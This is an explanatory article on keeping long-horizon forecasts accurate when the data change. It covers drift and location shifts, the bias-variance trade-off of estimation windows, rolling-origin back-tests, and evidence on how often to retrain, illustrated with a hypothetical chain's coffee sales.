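# Keeping long-horizon forecasts reliable when the data change: periodic retraining and changepoint-aware reweighting

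## Panels, horizons and the kinds of change that upset a forecast

Time series forecasting predicts a quantity's future values from its past values. A grocery chain forecasts sales to stock its shelves, and a finance ministry forecasts growth to set a budget. Almost every method estimates some regularity from old data and projects it forward. The forecast therefore depends on the data-generating process, the never directly observed mechanism behind the numbers, continuing to work as before. When that mechanism changes, accuracy usually falls. Forecasters can respond by re-estimating the model, changing which past data go into the estimate, or both. Which response helps depends a good deal on what has changed.

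Forecasters usually forecast many series at once. A panel is a set of records of many units over the same period, and retail sales are the standard example. The public dataset from the M5 forecasting competition contains 30,490 daily series of Walmart sales from 2011 to 2016, one for each product in each store. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) uses most of them, along with 15,053 weekly series from online sellers, to study how often a model needs refitting. A smaller, hypothetical chain might forecast the weekly sales of every product in every shop for the next thirteen weeks. One of its series records the packs of coffee sold in one shop, which vary randomly around an average of 100 a week with a standard deviation of 20.

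### One model or many

The chain can fit a local model to each series, with its own parameters. Or it can fit one global model, with a single set of parameters estimated from all the series, and apply it to each series' recent past.

Local modelling assumes nothing about what the series have in common, which seems safer, but it gives each model little data to learn from. Three years of weekly coffee sales make 156 observations, and Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, point out that even basic models overfit series this short, treating noise as pattern. Pooling the series solves this problem, but it appears to force one function on products that may have little in common.

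Using one global model for a whole panel is less restrictive than it seems. Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove that a single global function can produce any set of forecasts that a collection of local models produces for a panel, however different the series are. The proof requires functions that take each whole series as input. A global function that takes only the latest few observations must give the same forecast for two series that match over those observations but differ earlier, while local models could still treat them differently. A global model therefore needs a longer memory than the local models it replaces.

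### Looking back and looking ahead

That memory is the lookback, *L*, which is the number of recent observations the model takes as input for one forecast. The forecast horizon, *H*, is the number of periods ahead that the model predicts. In *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) write a forecasting model as a function from *L* numbers to *H* numbers. The lookback is different from the training history. For example, the coffee model may take the last 52 weeks as input even though its parameters were fitted to five years of data.

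Recursive forecasting reaches week thirteen by predicting one week ahead, feeding that forecast back into the same model as if it were an observation, and repeating. Direct forecasting uses a separate model for each horizon, so one model predicts week thirteen from today's data. The usual rule is that recursive forecasts have higher bias and lower variance than direct ones.

Green, Day and colleagues (2025) show in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* that the rule does not always hold. For the two-lag linear model they analyse, every direct two-step forecast has a recursive equivalent, so recursion adds no bias. In a test with small neural networks on a standard benchmark, the recursive version had lower error on average and varied more from run to run. This test is a counterexample to the rule, but it covered only one dataset and a two-step horizon, so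 it does not establish the opposite rule. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, treats the choice between recursive and direct forecasts as an empirical question.

Whichever strategy the chain picks, it must wait thirteen weeks to measure the error of a thirteen-week forecast. By then, the conditions that produced the error may have passed. Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026) design their method around this problem in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*.

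### What can change

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the model's inputs *X* (recent sales, price, promotions) changes, but the distribution of future sales *Y* given *X* stays the same. For example, the chain might start offering 40% off coffee after never discounting it by more than 10%. Customers respond to any given price as they would have before, so a model that captured the price response correctly remains correct. But its training data don't show how customers respond to a 40% discount, and a model built from decision trees will return its answer for the largest discount in those data.

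Concept drift is a change in how *Y* depends on *X*. For example, a 10% discount that used to add thirty packs to sales now adds ten. Nixtla, which develops the forecasting library MLForecast, lists retail causes in its documentation: tariffs that make a product more expensive and discounts less effective, a new competitor, and a refurbished store. Some papers call covariate shift "virtual" drift and concept drift "real" drift. One is *CaDrift* (2026), which describes a generator of synthetic data with drift.

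A location shift is a lasting change in the level around which a series moves. For example, a shop's coffee sales fall from 100 packs a week to 80 and stay there after a rival opens across the road. Papers classify such shifts differently. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) calls changes in a series' own mean or variance "temporal shift" and reserves "concept drift" for changed links with outside variables, so a single series cannot have concept drift. Berthelier and colleagues also apply the term to a change in what follows a given lookback, which can happen in a single series. Their usage suits forecasting better. The rival's arrival lowers the recent sales that the model takes as inputs, but it also changes the relationship between those inputs and later sales, because a run of weeks averaging 90 packs used to precede a recovery to 100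 and now precedes a decline to 80.

Location shifts deserve the most attention. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, argue that structural breaks, especially location shifts, cause forecast failure, while a badly specified model rarely does so by itself. A crude model of a stable process keeps making errors of the usual size, which its users already allow for. After a location shift, the errors are all in the same direction and stay that way.

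The noise can change too. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, count a change in error variance as a structural break even if every other parameter stays the same. Suppose a few cafés begin to buy coffee in bulk at irregular intervals, and the standard deviation doubles to 40 packs while the average stays at 100. The best point forecast is still 100, but the old 95% prediction interval of plus or minus 39 packs now contains only about two thirds of outcomes if the noise is normally distributed.

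All of these changes can come suddenly or slowly. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, contrast discrete breaks, which are few and possibly large, with continuous ones, in which the parameters move a little in every period. The continuous kind is gradual drift, as when the coffee shop's neighbourhood ages and sales slip by a fraction of a pack each week. Machine-learning authors, however, tend to call small steps "incremental" drift and to reserve "gradual" for a transition in which an old and a new process coexist, as *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) does.

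Discrete breaks divide the record into regimes, and a new regime may keep some features of the old one. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, distinguish pure structural change, where all coefficients change, from partial change, where some stay the same. A new rival across the road may lower the level of a café's coffee sales without changing the Christmas peak, so sales from earlier Decembers would still be good evidence about that peak.

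### Breaks that reverse

Now suppose there is no rival, but the council digs up the road for fifteen weeks. Sales drop to 80 and return to 100 when the road reopens. This is a temporary disruption, but while it lasts, a forecaster cannot distinguish it from a lasting break using the sales record alone.

*Adaptive local VAR for dynamic economic policy uncertainty spillover* (2023) simulates a regime that is interrupted and then returns, with 84 observations from the first regime, 15 from another, then 47 from the first again. All four versions of the method tested detected both breaks, even though they are close together. But even when both breaks are detected, a forecaster who keeps only the data since the latest one discards the 84 oldest observations, which are an excellent guide again after the second break. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) gives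 a costly real example from the financial crisis, when models estimated on short windows reflected none of the turbulence of earlier periods.

Disruptions can also be brief or recurring. Castle and Clements's *Robust approaches to forecasting* lists impulses, or one-off disturbances, separately from location shifts among the problems a forecaster may face when making a forecast. Change in which an old regime keeps returning, as with the seasons, is usually called recurrent drift. For the coffee shop, the best evidence on whether the fall in sales will last is the council's schedule of works, not the sales data.

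### Where the error comes from

The standard measure of error for point forecasts is the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. It has three parts. Noise is the variation that no model could have predicted. Squared bias comes from forecasts that are too high or too low on average. Estimation variance arises because a different sample of weeks would have given somewhat different parameters.

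Green and colleagues study the bias that arises because a class of models cannot express the true pattern, which is present even when nothing changes. After a break, data from the old process add further bias, and this is the part that forecasters can control by choosing which data to use.

For the simplest case, a series that varies around a level with a single break in that level, Pesaran and colleagues give the split exactly. The forecast is a weighted average of past observations, with weights that sum to one. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and let λ, the break size, be the change in level divided by σ. Then, for a forecast one period ahead,

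MSFE / σ² = 1 + λ² × (total weight on pre-break observations)² + (sum of all squared weights).

The 1 is the noise, the middle term is squared bias, and the last term is estimation variance. Old observations lower the estimation variance, because random errors cancel better in an average over more weeks, but they raise the squared bias, because they pull the average towards the old level.

Take 100 weeks of coffee sales with a break ten weeks ago. The chain can average all the weeks or only the last ten:

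| Fall in level | Weeks averaged | Noise | Squared bias | Estimation variance | MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 packs (λ = 0.25) | all 100 | 400 | 20 | 4 | 424 |
| 5 packs (λ = 0.25) | last 10 | 400 | 0 | 40 | 440 |
| 20 packs (λ = 1) | all 100 | 400 | 324 | 4 | 728 |
| 20 packs (λ = 1) | last 10 | 400 | 0 | 40 | 440 |

Keeping the outdated data is worthwhile when sales fall by 5 packs but a serious mistake when they fall by 20. Keeping and dropping the data work equally well when sales fall by just under 7 packs, a third of the noise.

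That threshold drops as new data arrive. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 250 observations on each side of the break. The average of all 500 falls halfway between the two levels, so its squared bias is close to a quarter of the squared shift. With the coffee shop's noise, the full record would then give the better forecast only if the shift were smaller than 2 packs. Pesaran and Timmermann likewise find that in regression models, pre-break data help most when the break is small and recent, and also when the noise rose at the break, because the older observations are then more precise.

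The formula assumes that the date and size of the break are known, but the size is hard to estimate soon after a break because there is little data. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* concludes that there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose the window or the weights. The formula also assumes that nothing changes between the last observation and the period being forecast, which is less likely to hold over thirteen weeks than over one.

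### Three meanings of "updating the model"

Practitioners use the word "update" for three different operations, and much confusion follows.

One option is to feed a fixed model fresh inputs. MLForecast's `update()` function does this by appending the latest observations and recalculating lagged values and calendar features. Nixtla's tutorial calls this "incremental learning", although the model's parameters don't change.

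A forecaster can also refit the parameters. Periodic retraining means doing this once every *r* periods, where *r* is the retraining interval. *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models* (Spiliotis and Petropoulos, 2024) compares policies ranging from choosing the model's form again and re-estimating everything at each review, through re-estimating only some parameters, to leaving the model unchanged.

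The remaining operation is to change which past data the model is fitted to, or how much each observation counts. An expanding estimation window uses the whole record, a rolling window uses the latest *W* periods, and a post-break window starts at the estimated break. Changepoint-aware reweighting is more flexible because it keeps observations from both sides of the break and weights them differently.

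The coffee shop shows how much these can differ. Sales fell permanently from 100 to 80 ten weeks ago. Suppose the chain's model starts from the latest week's sales and closes half of the remaining gap to a long-run level of 100 with each week ahead. Fresh inputs lower next week's forecast to 90, but the forecast for week thirteen is back at 100. If the chain re-estimates the long-run level as the average of all 100 weeks, it gets 98. The long-range forecast comes near 80 only if the chain also drops or discounts the old weeks.

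Some models benefit more from fresh inputs than this one does. Reversible instance normalization, a common technique, subtracts each lookback window's mean before forecasting and adds it back afterwards, so the forecast reflects a new level without refitting. When Berthelier and colleagues used it to forecast electricity use 24 steps ahead for the same customers on later dates, mean squared error fell to 8.5, from 20.6 under ordinary normalization. On road traffic, where levels differed little between periods and sensors, it made forecasts somewhat worse. A model that uses it will also carry a temporary dip into the forecast as readily as a lasting one.

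Retraining thus determines when the parameters change, while the data behind them depend on the reweighting. Zanotti's experiments vary the retraining schedule but use an expanding window for every refit. A chain that refits each quarter could also reweight the data each time.

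## How accuracy falls after a break, and how to measure the loss

If a shop's coffee sales fall from 100 packs a week to 80 and the grocery chain does nothing, how much accuracy it loses depends on how its model uses recent sales. The table gives the MSFE of four ways to forecast next week's sales, for a break after 90 weeks at the old level. The noise still has a standard deviation of 20 packs and is independent from week to week.

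| Forecast for next week | Before the break | 1 week after | 10 weeks after | 52 weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100 | 400 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Average of all weeks so far, recalculated weekly | 404 | 796 | 728 | 563 |
| Halfway between 100 and the latest week's sales | 500 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| The latest week's sales | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

"Always 100" is a fitted mean that nobody has refitted. Its forecasts are 20 packs too high every week, which doubles the MSFE for as long as the model stays in use. Recalculating the average each week reduces this bias, but slowly, because after a year at the new level, 90 of the 142 weeks in the average still date from before the break.

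The halfway forecast comes from the previous section's model, which captures half of the fall without refitting, but its forecasts return to 100 at long horizons. The model's MSFE thirteen weeks ahead is 800.

Using the latest week's sales as the forecast removes all the bias one week after the break. But each forecast then includes a full week's noise, so the MSFE is 800 even when the level is stable. With this much noise, the latest week's sales give a lower MSFE than the outdated mean only if the level moves by more than 20 packs.

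### How three standard methods respond

In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this kind. They work at Nixtla, and SynForecast is the company's library for generating artificial time series. They generated panels of 300 monthly series, each 144 months long, and a second version of each panel that was identical up to a chosen month, when the level shifted by three times the series' median standard deviation. Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions, so any difference in error came from the break. The team repeated this with five sets of panels.

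Seasonal Naive repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. AutoETS selects and fits an exponential smoothing model, which updates its estimates of level, trend and seasonal pattern over the whole history. NHITS is a neural network, here with a lookback of 18 months. The error measure is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is the average absolute error divided by the average absolute year-on-year change in the training data. Each error with a break in the table is the method's error without a break plus the reported increase.

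| Date of the break | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 72 months before the forecast | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 36 months before | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 18 months before | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| 6 months before | 2.15 | 0.96 | 2.11 |
| 1 month before | 2.63 | 2.25 | 2.62 |
| 6 months into the forecast period | 2.15 | 2.09 | 2.05 |

In the Seasonal Naive column, the increase in error depends on how many forecasts copy months from the old level. When the break is six months old, 12 of the 18 forecasts do, and when it is one month old, 17 do. The increases in error, 1.14 and 1.62, are in almost exactly that ratio. Once the break is more than a year old, the method copies only months from the new level, and the break no longer increases the error.

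NHITS forecasts much less accurately when a break falls inside its lookback, probably because few or none of its training windows contained a jump. A break older than the lookback has almost no effect. Results for a break 18 months back, right at the edge of the lookback, varied a lot between panels.

AutoETS needs some data from after the break before it can adjust. One month after the break it does nearly as badly as the others, but by six months its error is close to normal. It never recovers completely, and a break six years old still adds 0.07 to its error. Perhaps the old jump makes the fitted model follow recent data more closely than a stable series requires.

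The test used a large shift, artificial series and a small network, so its numbers will not carry over to a real shop, but the dependence on timing should. No method predicted a break that came during the forecast period, and how fast each one recovered afterwards depended on how much old data it was still using.

### Why location shifts get most of the blame

The general argument comes from *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* (Clements and Hendry, 2008), which defines forecast failure as accuracy significantly worse than the model's past fit or earlier forecasting record would lead one to expect. An inaccurate forecast can therefore avoid failure. Copying last week's coffee sales is a poor forecast in every column of the first table, but its accuracy is never significantly worse than its record would suggest.

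They argue largely by ruling out other causes. A badly specified model, as noted in the previous section, was already making larger errors before the break, and so was a model with imprecisely estimated parameters, so neither fault by itself can explain a sudden deterioration. This argument suits small econometric models better than flexible machine-learning models, which can fit their training data far more closely than new data. For flexible models, the fair benchmark is the error on pre-break data that the model did not train on.

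Clements and Hendry then ask which changes make forecasts less accurate. They simulated two variables that each depend on the previous values of both. When they changed every intercept and feedback coefficient by between 30 and 100 standard deviations of the error, the series looked almost the same as before, because they had chosen the changes to keep the long-run means fixed. When they moved only the long-run means, by three standard deviations, the series looked very different. Most forecasting models pull their forecasts back towards an estimated long-run mean, so they keep pulling towards the wrong value if the true mean has moved.

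Clements and Hendry's main real example is M1, a measure of the British money supply. In 1984 banks began to pay interest on current accounts, so people chose to hold more money in them. A model fitted to data from 1964 to mid-1985, whose money equation had been stable for almost a decade, forecast falls in real money holdings during their fastest rise on record. Over the next four years, almost all the outcomes fell outside its one-quarter-ahead 95% intervals. When Clements and Hendry put the same estimated model into differences, so that it forecast from recent changes and no longer returned to an old level, most of the bias disappeared.

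The original model's forecasts of growth in money holdings were mostly more accurate several quarters ahead than one quarter ahead, because the reform had raised the level of holdings but not their long-run growth rate. Whether a longer horizon makes a break more harmful depends on whether the break changed the value the forecast settles on.

Hendry (2000) reached the same ranking by classifying forecast errors in a way that does not depend on any particular model. He found that shifts in deterministic terms, such as intercepts and trends, are a major cause of systematic failure, and that other sources seem to matter less.

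The M1 example blurs the line between a location shift and a badly specified model. The model left out the interest rate on M1, which did no harm while that rate was zero but made the forecasts fail badly once it changed in 1984. So the claim that misspecification alone does not cause failure holds only while the omitted variables keep their old averages. Clements and Hendry accept that omitting an important variable does harm if the variable later changes markedly. For the coffee shop, the equivalent is a model with no input for competitors, fitted when the town had none.

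Another reply comes from the same school. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2023) find that a model which allows for past location shifts can forecast worse than one which ignores them, if the shifts really came from a change in the series' dynamics. They therefore extend the older classification of forecast errors to include the distance between the latest observation and the long-run mean. For example, if coffee sales now take longer to recover from a bad week, an outdated estimate of the recovery speed harms the forecast when sales are far below average, but not when they are at their average.

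Economists writing for the Economics Observatory call location shifts, or changes in level, the basic cause of forecast failure, though they point out that slow change can cause trouble too. Their claim depends partly on defining failure as doing worse than before, which leaves out models that were always bad and the money they cost. Still, when forecasts that used to be good turn bad and the errors all have the same sign, a shift in level is the first thing to look for.

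### When a learned relationship goes out of date

The models discussed so far forecast a series mainly from its own past values. Many panel models instead learn how a target depends on other features, and those relationships can also stop holding.

Song and Kim (2026), in *PaGNet*, forecast measures of tax avoidance one year ahead for a panel of 1,754 listed Korean firms. Two of these, the accrual measures, capture the gap between a firm's reported profit and its taxable income. The models predicted them from items such as assets, sales and cash flow. The score is R-squared, which is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than predicting the average outcome, and negative for worse ones.

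Song and Kim trained their model and six competitors on data ending in 2017 and tested them on outcomes from 2022. All seven scored between −0.18 and −0.08 on the accrual measures. Copying each firm's value from the year before, which the study calls a naive AR(1), scored between 0.62 and 0.76.

That comparison favours copying, because the learned models in this test did not have last year's value of the target as an input. In the study's main test, on outcomes from 2024, adding that value raised the PaGNet model's scores from 0.43 and 0.44 to 0.84 and 0.85. Some of the gap in 2022 is therefore due to the missing input rather than an outdated relationship. Copying also predicted poorly on the two measures based on effective tax rates, which change sharply from year to year. Its R-squared on them was well below zero in every test.

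The age of the model cannot fully explain the result of the 2022 test, which Song and Kim call "far-horizon". The training data for the 2024 test also ended five years earlier, in 2019, and the PaGNet model still explained over 40% of the variance without the previous year's value. The 2022 models had two fewer years of training data and were tested on a different year. Song and Kim attribute the 2022 result to the difference between the training data and a target year that followed a shock.

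The best-known study of model "ageing" is *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), in which Vela and colleagues tracked how the quality of standard machine-learning models changed with the time since training, on data from healthcare, transport, finance and weather. Quality declined in 91% of cases. A decline with age could come from sudden breaks rather than steady wear. If breaks hit different series at different dates, the error on each series jumps once, but the average error across all of them rises smoothly with model age. Someone who saw only the average might refit every model at regular intervals, when most might need no refit and a few might need one at once. More recent experiments, such as Zanotti's, vary the retraining interval directly.

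### Running a rolling-origin back-test

The chain can measure how much accuracy its forecasts lose after a break by testing the model on past data. It picks a week as the forecast origin, say week 200, fits the model to the data up to then, forecasts weeks 201 to 213, and stores the forecasts with the outcomes. Then it moves the origin forward by a week and repeats. Some origins need to fall before a break and some after it.

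A year of weekly origins gives 52 sets of forecasts, but these are far from 52 independent tests because neighbouring thirteen-week periods overlap almost completely. Only four such periods fit into the year without overlapping. Any test of whether one method beats another has to allow for this overlap.

The number of forecast origins can even reverse a ranking. Clements and Hendry recount a 1999 study by Eitrheim, Husebø and Nymoen, who compared the Norwegian central bank's model with a simple forecast that, in effect, extends the latest growth rate. Over a single run of twelve quarters, the bank's model did best and the simple forecast worst. When they split the same twelve quarters into three parts and assessed each separately, the simple forecast did best. Extending the latest growth rate produces large errors over a long stretch, but each new start lets the forecast include any shift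 since the last one.

#### Using only what was known

At each forecast origin, the chain may use only the data it had at the time, before any later revisions. Official statistics often change after publication. For example, the first estimate of US GDP growth for the first quarter of 2022 was −1.4%, and the third was −1.6%. Retail records also change when customers return goods or a shop reports late.

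Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, measured how much data revisions matter for forecasts of American inflation. They used an archive that keeps every published value of a series with its publication date, so they could look up the latest figure available on any past date. They re-estimated eight models every month, once on the data available at the time and once on the final revised data, and forecast inflation 3, 6 and 12 months ahead.

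The differences in accuracy were mostly small. The largest was for a linear regression with nine predictors. Its root mean squared error at 12 months was 2.17 percentage points on the original data and 1.78 on the revised data. A forecaster who tested it on revised data would have expected errors 18% smaller than the real ones. Even this difference was not statistically significant, with only about 200 overlapping forecasts.

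The choice of data had a clearer effect on which predictors the models relied on. PCE inflation, a measure of consumer prices, was the most important of nine predictors in a random forest (an average of many decision trees) using revised data, but only the sixth most important using the original data. Agyekum and Obese conclude that its importance was largely due to hindsight. There is some reason to doubt this, because they report revisions to PCE inflation with a standard deviation of more than 3 percentage points, against 0.1 for the ordinary consumer price index. That is suspiciously large for a price index, and a change in the index's base year between releases could have produced it.

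The same rule applies to the training targets, where it is easier to break by accident. A thirteen-week-ahead training example that starts in week 190 has its answer in week 203. That answer is still unknown in week 200, so the newest example the chain can use then starts in week 187. But the historical file contains all the answers, so a program that selects training examples by their starting week will include, without warning, about twelve whose answers come after week 200.

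Agyekum and Obese write that each model used the training observations "available up to that point", which does not make clear how they treated these late answers. The error of gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, rose only from 0.87 to 0.91 between the 3-month and 6-month horizons, while the error from assuming that inflation would stay where it was rose from 0.81 to 1.29. Gradient boosting may be that good at six months, but answers leaking into the training data could also produce this pattern. They also used the final revised inflation figures as targets in both versions of the test, which probably matters little because revisions to consumer price inflation are small.

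With a pretrained forecaster the problem goes deeper, since the data behind its original training may include the test period.

#### Controls

The refitted model's error means little by itself. The chain should compare it with the errors of two other forecasts made from the same origins. One is from a frozen copy of the model, which receives fresh inputs but keeps its original parameters. The other is a naive forecast, such as sales from the same week last year.

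When errors rise after a certain date, refitting has worked if the frozen model gets worse and the refitted one does not. If both get worse while the naive forecast holds steady, the relationship has probably changed and the refitted model still uses too much old data, as happened when the coffee shop averaged all its weeks. If all three get worse and stay worse, the noise has probably grown, as it did when cafés began buying in bulk, and no choice of training data will bring the errors back down. In Song and Kim's test, negative scores alone could have meant that 2022 was unpredictable, but the naive forecast, which copied the previous year's values, showed that it was not.

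#### Sorting the errors

For every forecast, the chain should record the horizon, the time since the last refit and the time since the series' latest break. It needs both times because, six weeks after a refit, one shop's model may still be accurate while another's has been wrong for a month after a break. Averaging errors by time since refit alone would mix the two.

Sorting the errors by time since the break requires a date for the break, which the chain may only have worked out much later. Using that date to sort the errors is acceptable as long as the forecasts themselves were made without hindsight.

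### What a yearly average hides

*Comment on "Economic Forecasting in a Changing World"* accepts Clements and Hendry's assumptions as realistic but examines how mean squared forecast errors can mislead. Averaging these errors over a mostly calm period can easily make them misleading.

Suppose the shop's coffee sales fall to 80 packs after week 46 of a 52-week test year, and the model always forecasts 100. The MSFE is 400 for the first 46 weeks and 800 for the last six, so the average for the year is 446. The typical error for the year (the square root of the MSFE) rises only from 20 packs to 21, too small a change for anyone to investigate. But the typical error since the break is 28 packs, and it will stay there. If the break hit only one shop in ten, the typical error for the whole chain over the year would be 20.1 packs.

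In their inflation study, Agyekum and Obese plotted forecast errors over a moving 24-month window. Errors for all four models they showed spiked sharply beginning in 2021, as inflation surged after the pandemic. Their full-sample figures, which start in 2007, combine that episode with many years when forecasting was much easier.

The coffee chain would have noticed the problem sooner if it had averaged its errors over a moving window. The average error over the last six weeks of the year is about 20 packs in one direction, with a standard error of about 8, so it is clearly more than noise. The average error over the whole year is 2.3 packs, which is less than its standard error of 2.8 and could easily be noise.

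A test year with no break can also mislead by favouring the wrong model. NHITS had the lowest error of the three methods on the unbroken series of Sprangers and colleagues, but six months after a shift its error was more than twice that of AutoETS.

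## Retraining on a schedule: how often, and on how much history

Many forecasters refit their models at fixed intervals, whether or not anything seems to have changed. The usual interval, *r*, differs a lot between fields. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020), a review of that field, recommends daily refits, or 365 in a one-year test. Retailers usually refit a global model weekly, according to Zanotti. ING, a Dutch bank, refits the models that forecast the load on its servers monthly. In *Prepared for the Unknown*, Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025) explain that more frequent refits might help, but computing time and the checks on each new version make this difficult.

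Besides choosing how often to retrain, the grocery chain must decide how much of the model to update each time and how far back the training data should go.

### How much of the model to reopen

The lightest refit only re-estimates the model's parameters. A heavier one also reselects the model's form, such as whether exponential smoothing includes a trend, or retunes settings such as decision tree depth.

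Spiliotis and Petropoulos compared several of these options for local models. They found that policies that re-estimated some parameters, without always reselecting the model form, were at least as accurate as redoing everything at each review and took much less computing time. They report similar results for popular machine-learning methods.

In *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, Katz (2026) tested how often a model's form should be chosen again, using exponential smoothing on all 47,982 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition. Choosing the form again on an infrequent fixed schedule gave forecasts as accurate as choosing it at every review, because the choice of form made little difference on average.

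Katz also works out when a fixed schedule makes sense. The general rule is to choose the model's form again once the expected avoidable loss exceeds the cost of doing so. This rule gives a fixed interval if evidence against the current form builds up at the same steady rate for every series. Slow drift might come close to meeting that condition, but an event that affects only one series, such as a rival opening across the road from one shop, does not.

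There is less evidence on retuning settings. ING retunes at each refit but tries only a few options to save time. Zanotti kept the settings fixed throughout.

### How much of an old bias survives a refit

Refitting adds new data to the training set, but it doesn't necessarily remove the old data. In the coffee example, ten weeks after sales fell from 100 packs to 80, a mean refitted on an expanding window of 100 weeks still has 90% of the bias the drop caused. With a rolling window of 24 weeks, 14 of them from before the drop, 58% of the bias remains. With exponential weights, where each week counts 0.95 times as much as the week after it, about 60% remains.

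The formula from Pesaran and colleagues turns these shares into errors for next week's forecast:

| Data behind the fitted mean | Old bias left after 10 weeks | MSFE after 10 weeks | MSFE after 52 weeks | MSFE with no break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding window | 90% | 728 | 563 | 404 |
| Latest 24 weeks | 58% | 553 | 417 | 417 |
| Exponential weights of 0.95 | 60% | 553 | 412 | 410 |

The two shorter memories lose little accuracy when nothing changes. Ten weeks after the break, they still have more than half of the old bias, but after a year they have almost fully recovered. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* points out that a fixed rolling window mixes old and new data for about one window length after a break. In its simulations with breaks, rolling windows of 250 to 750 observations all did better than the full record. The shortest did best, even though the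 longer ones gave less variable estimates.

The choice of window can matter more than the retraining interval. The next table shows the average MSFE over the first year after the same break, for a chain whose last scheduled refit came just before the break.

| Refits | Whole record | Latest 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 659 | 482 |
| Every 13 weeks | 689 | 538 |
| None | 804 | 817 |

When the model is trained on the whole record, weekly refits improve on quarterly ones by only 4%. Quarterly refits on the latest 24 weeks do better than weekly refits on the whole record. These differences depend on the size of the break, and they would be smaller for a model that also uses recent sales as inputs. If sales had fallen by 5 packs instead of 20, weekly refits would give an MSFE of about 420 whether they used the latest 24 weeks or the whole record.

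Real data do not always show such a clear difference. *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions* (2026) compares several forecasting methods on both kinds of window. The conclusions about the methods were the same for both windows before COVID-19 and differed slightly during and after it. But the scores were ratios to a simple benchmark, so a window that made every method worse, including the benchmark, could have left them unchanged.

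Training only on recent data also uses less energy. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) measured savings of up to 25%, though its models predicted disk and computing-job failures rather than time series.

### Zanotti's test of the retraining interval

Zanotti trained global models on 28,298 daily series from M5 and 15,053 weekly series from VN1, the competition with data from online sellers. The ten models were a pooled linear regression, four methods based on decision trees (random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and five neural networks, including an LSTM. Random forest and the LSTM ran only on VN1 because they took so long to train.

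Each model forecast 28 days ahead from every day of a test year, or 13 weeks ahead from every week. Zanotti tried ten retraining intervals on each dataset, ranging from one week to the whole year. With the whole-year interval, the model was fitted only once, before the test began. Every refit re-estimated the whole model on an expanding window.

The point error in the table is the root mean squared error, scaled by the errors of a naive forecast on the training data. The quantile error averages a similar scaled penalty over 14 quantiles, which are the limits of prediction intervals from 50% to 99%. Lower is better for both. "Monthly" means every 30 days on M5 and every four weeks on VN1.

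| Data and model | Point error: weekly refits | Monthly | None | Quantile error: weekly refits | Monthly | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5, linear regression | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.759 | 0.268 | 0.269 | 0.274 |
| M5, XGBoost | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.736 | 0.245 | 0.247 | 0.254 |
| M5, CatBoost | 0.931 | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.282 | 0.276 | 0.272 |
| M5, NHITS | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.807 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.279 |
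| VN1, random forest | 1.871 | 1.868 | 1.840 | 1.220 | 1.224 | 1.326 |
| VN1, multilayer perceptron | 1.554 | 1.472 | 1.455 | 0.806 | 0.795 | 0.847 |
| VN1, NHITS | 1.705 | 1.556 | 1.451 | 0.992 | 0.894 | 0.862 |

On M5, skipping refits entirely instead of refitting weekly left point error unchanged or slightly lower for seven of the eight models. The exception was CatBoost, whose error varied with no clear relation to the refit interval but was never more than about 2% above its level with weekly refits. Zanotti concludes that any loss of point accuracy stayed below 5%.

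On VN1, refitting less often mostly gave better results, and for NHITS the error fell by 15%. Some of the weekly NHITS refits may have turned out badly by chance. NHITS scored 1.460 with refits every eight weeks and 1.528 with refits every ten, a difference that looks more like luck in training than an effect of the interval.

Only five of the ten models in the VN1 results are useful for judging how often to retrain. The LSTM and another network, the TCN, both had a point error of 1.960 at all ten intervals. Two different networks are unlikely to match so exactly unless both produce nearly the same trivial forecast. Linear regression, LightGBM and CatBoost had errors two to five times those of the best network, so their response to refitting hardly matters.

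Skipping refits hurt quantile forecasts more than point forecasts. On M5, quantile error rose by 2% to 5% without refits for every model except CatBoost. With monthly refits, the rise was below 3%. Results on VN1 were mixed, as the error rose by 9% for random forest but fell for NHITS. Zanotti set the width of the intervals from each model's errors on held-out data, and the typical size of those errors can change even when the best point forecast does not. Zanotti therefore recommends refitting about once a month when intervals matter and less often when only point forecasts do.

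Zanotti also looked for the best retraining interval for each series. For point forecasts, it was typically three to four weeks on M5 and eight to ten weeks on VN1. For quantile forecasts, it was typically about two weeks on M5 and four weeks on VN1. Because the differences in accuracy are so small, the interval that did best for a series in one year may have done so by chance.

The main limitation, which Zanotti states, is that neither dataset shows strong drift. The experiments show that frequent refits add little while demand patterns stay much the same, but not whether the chain could do without refits after a rival has taken a fifth of its coffee sales.

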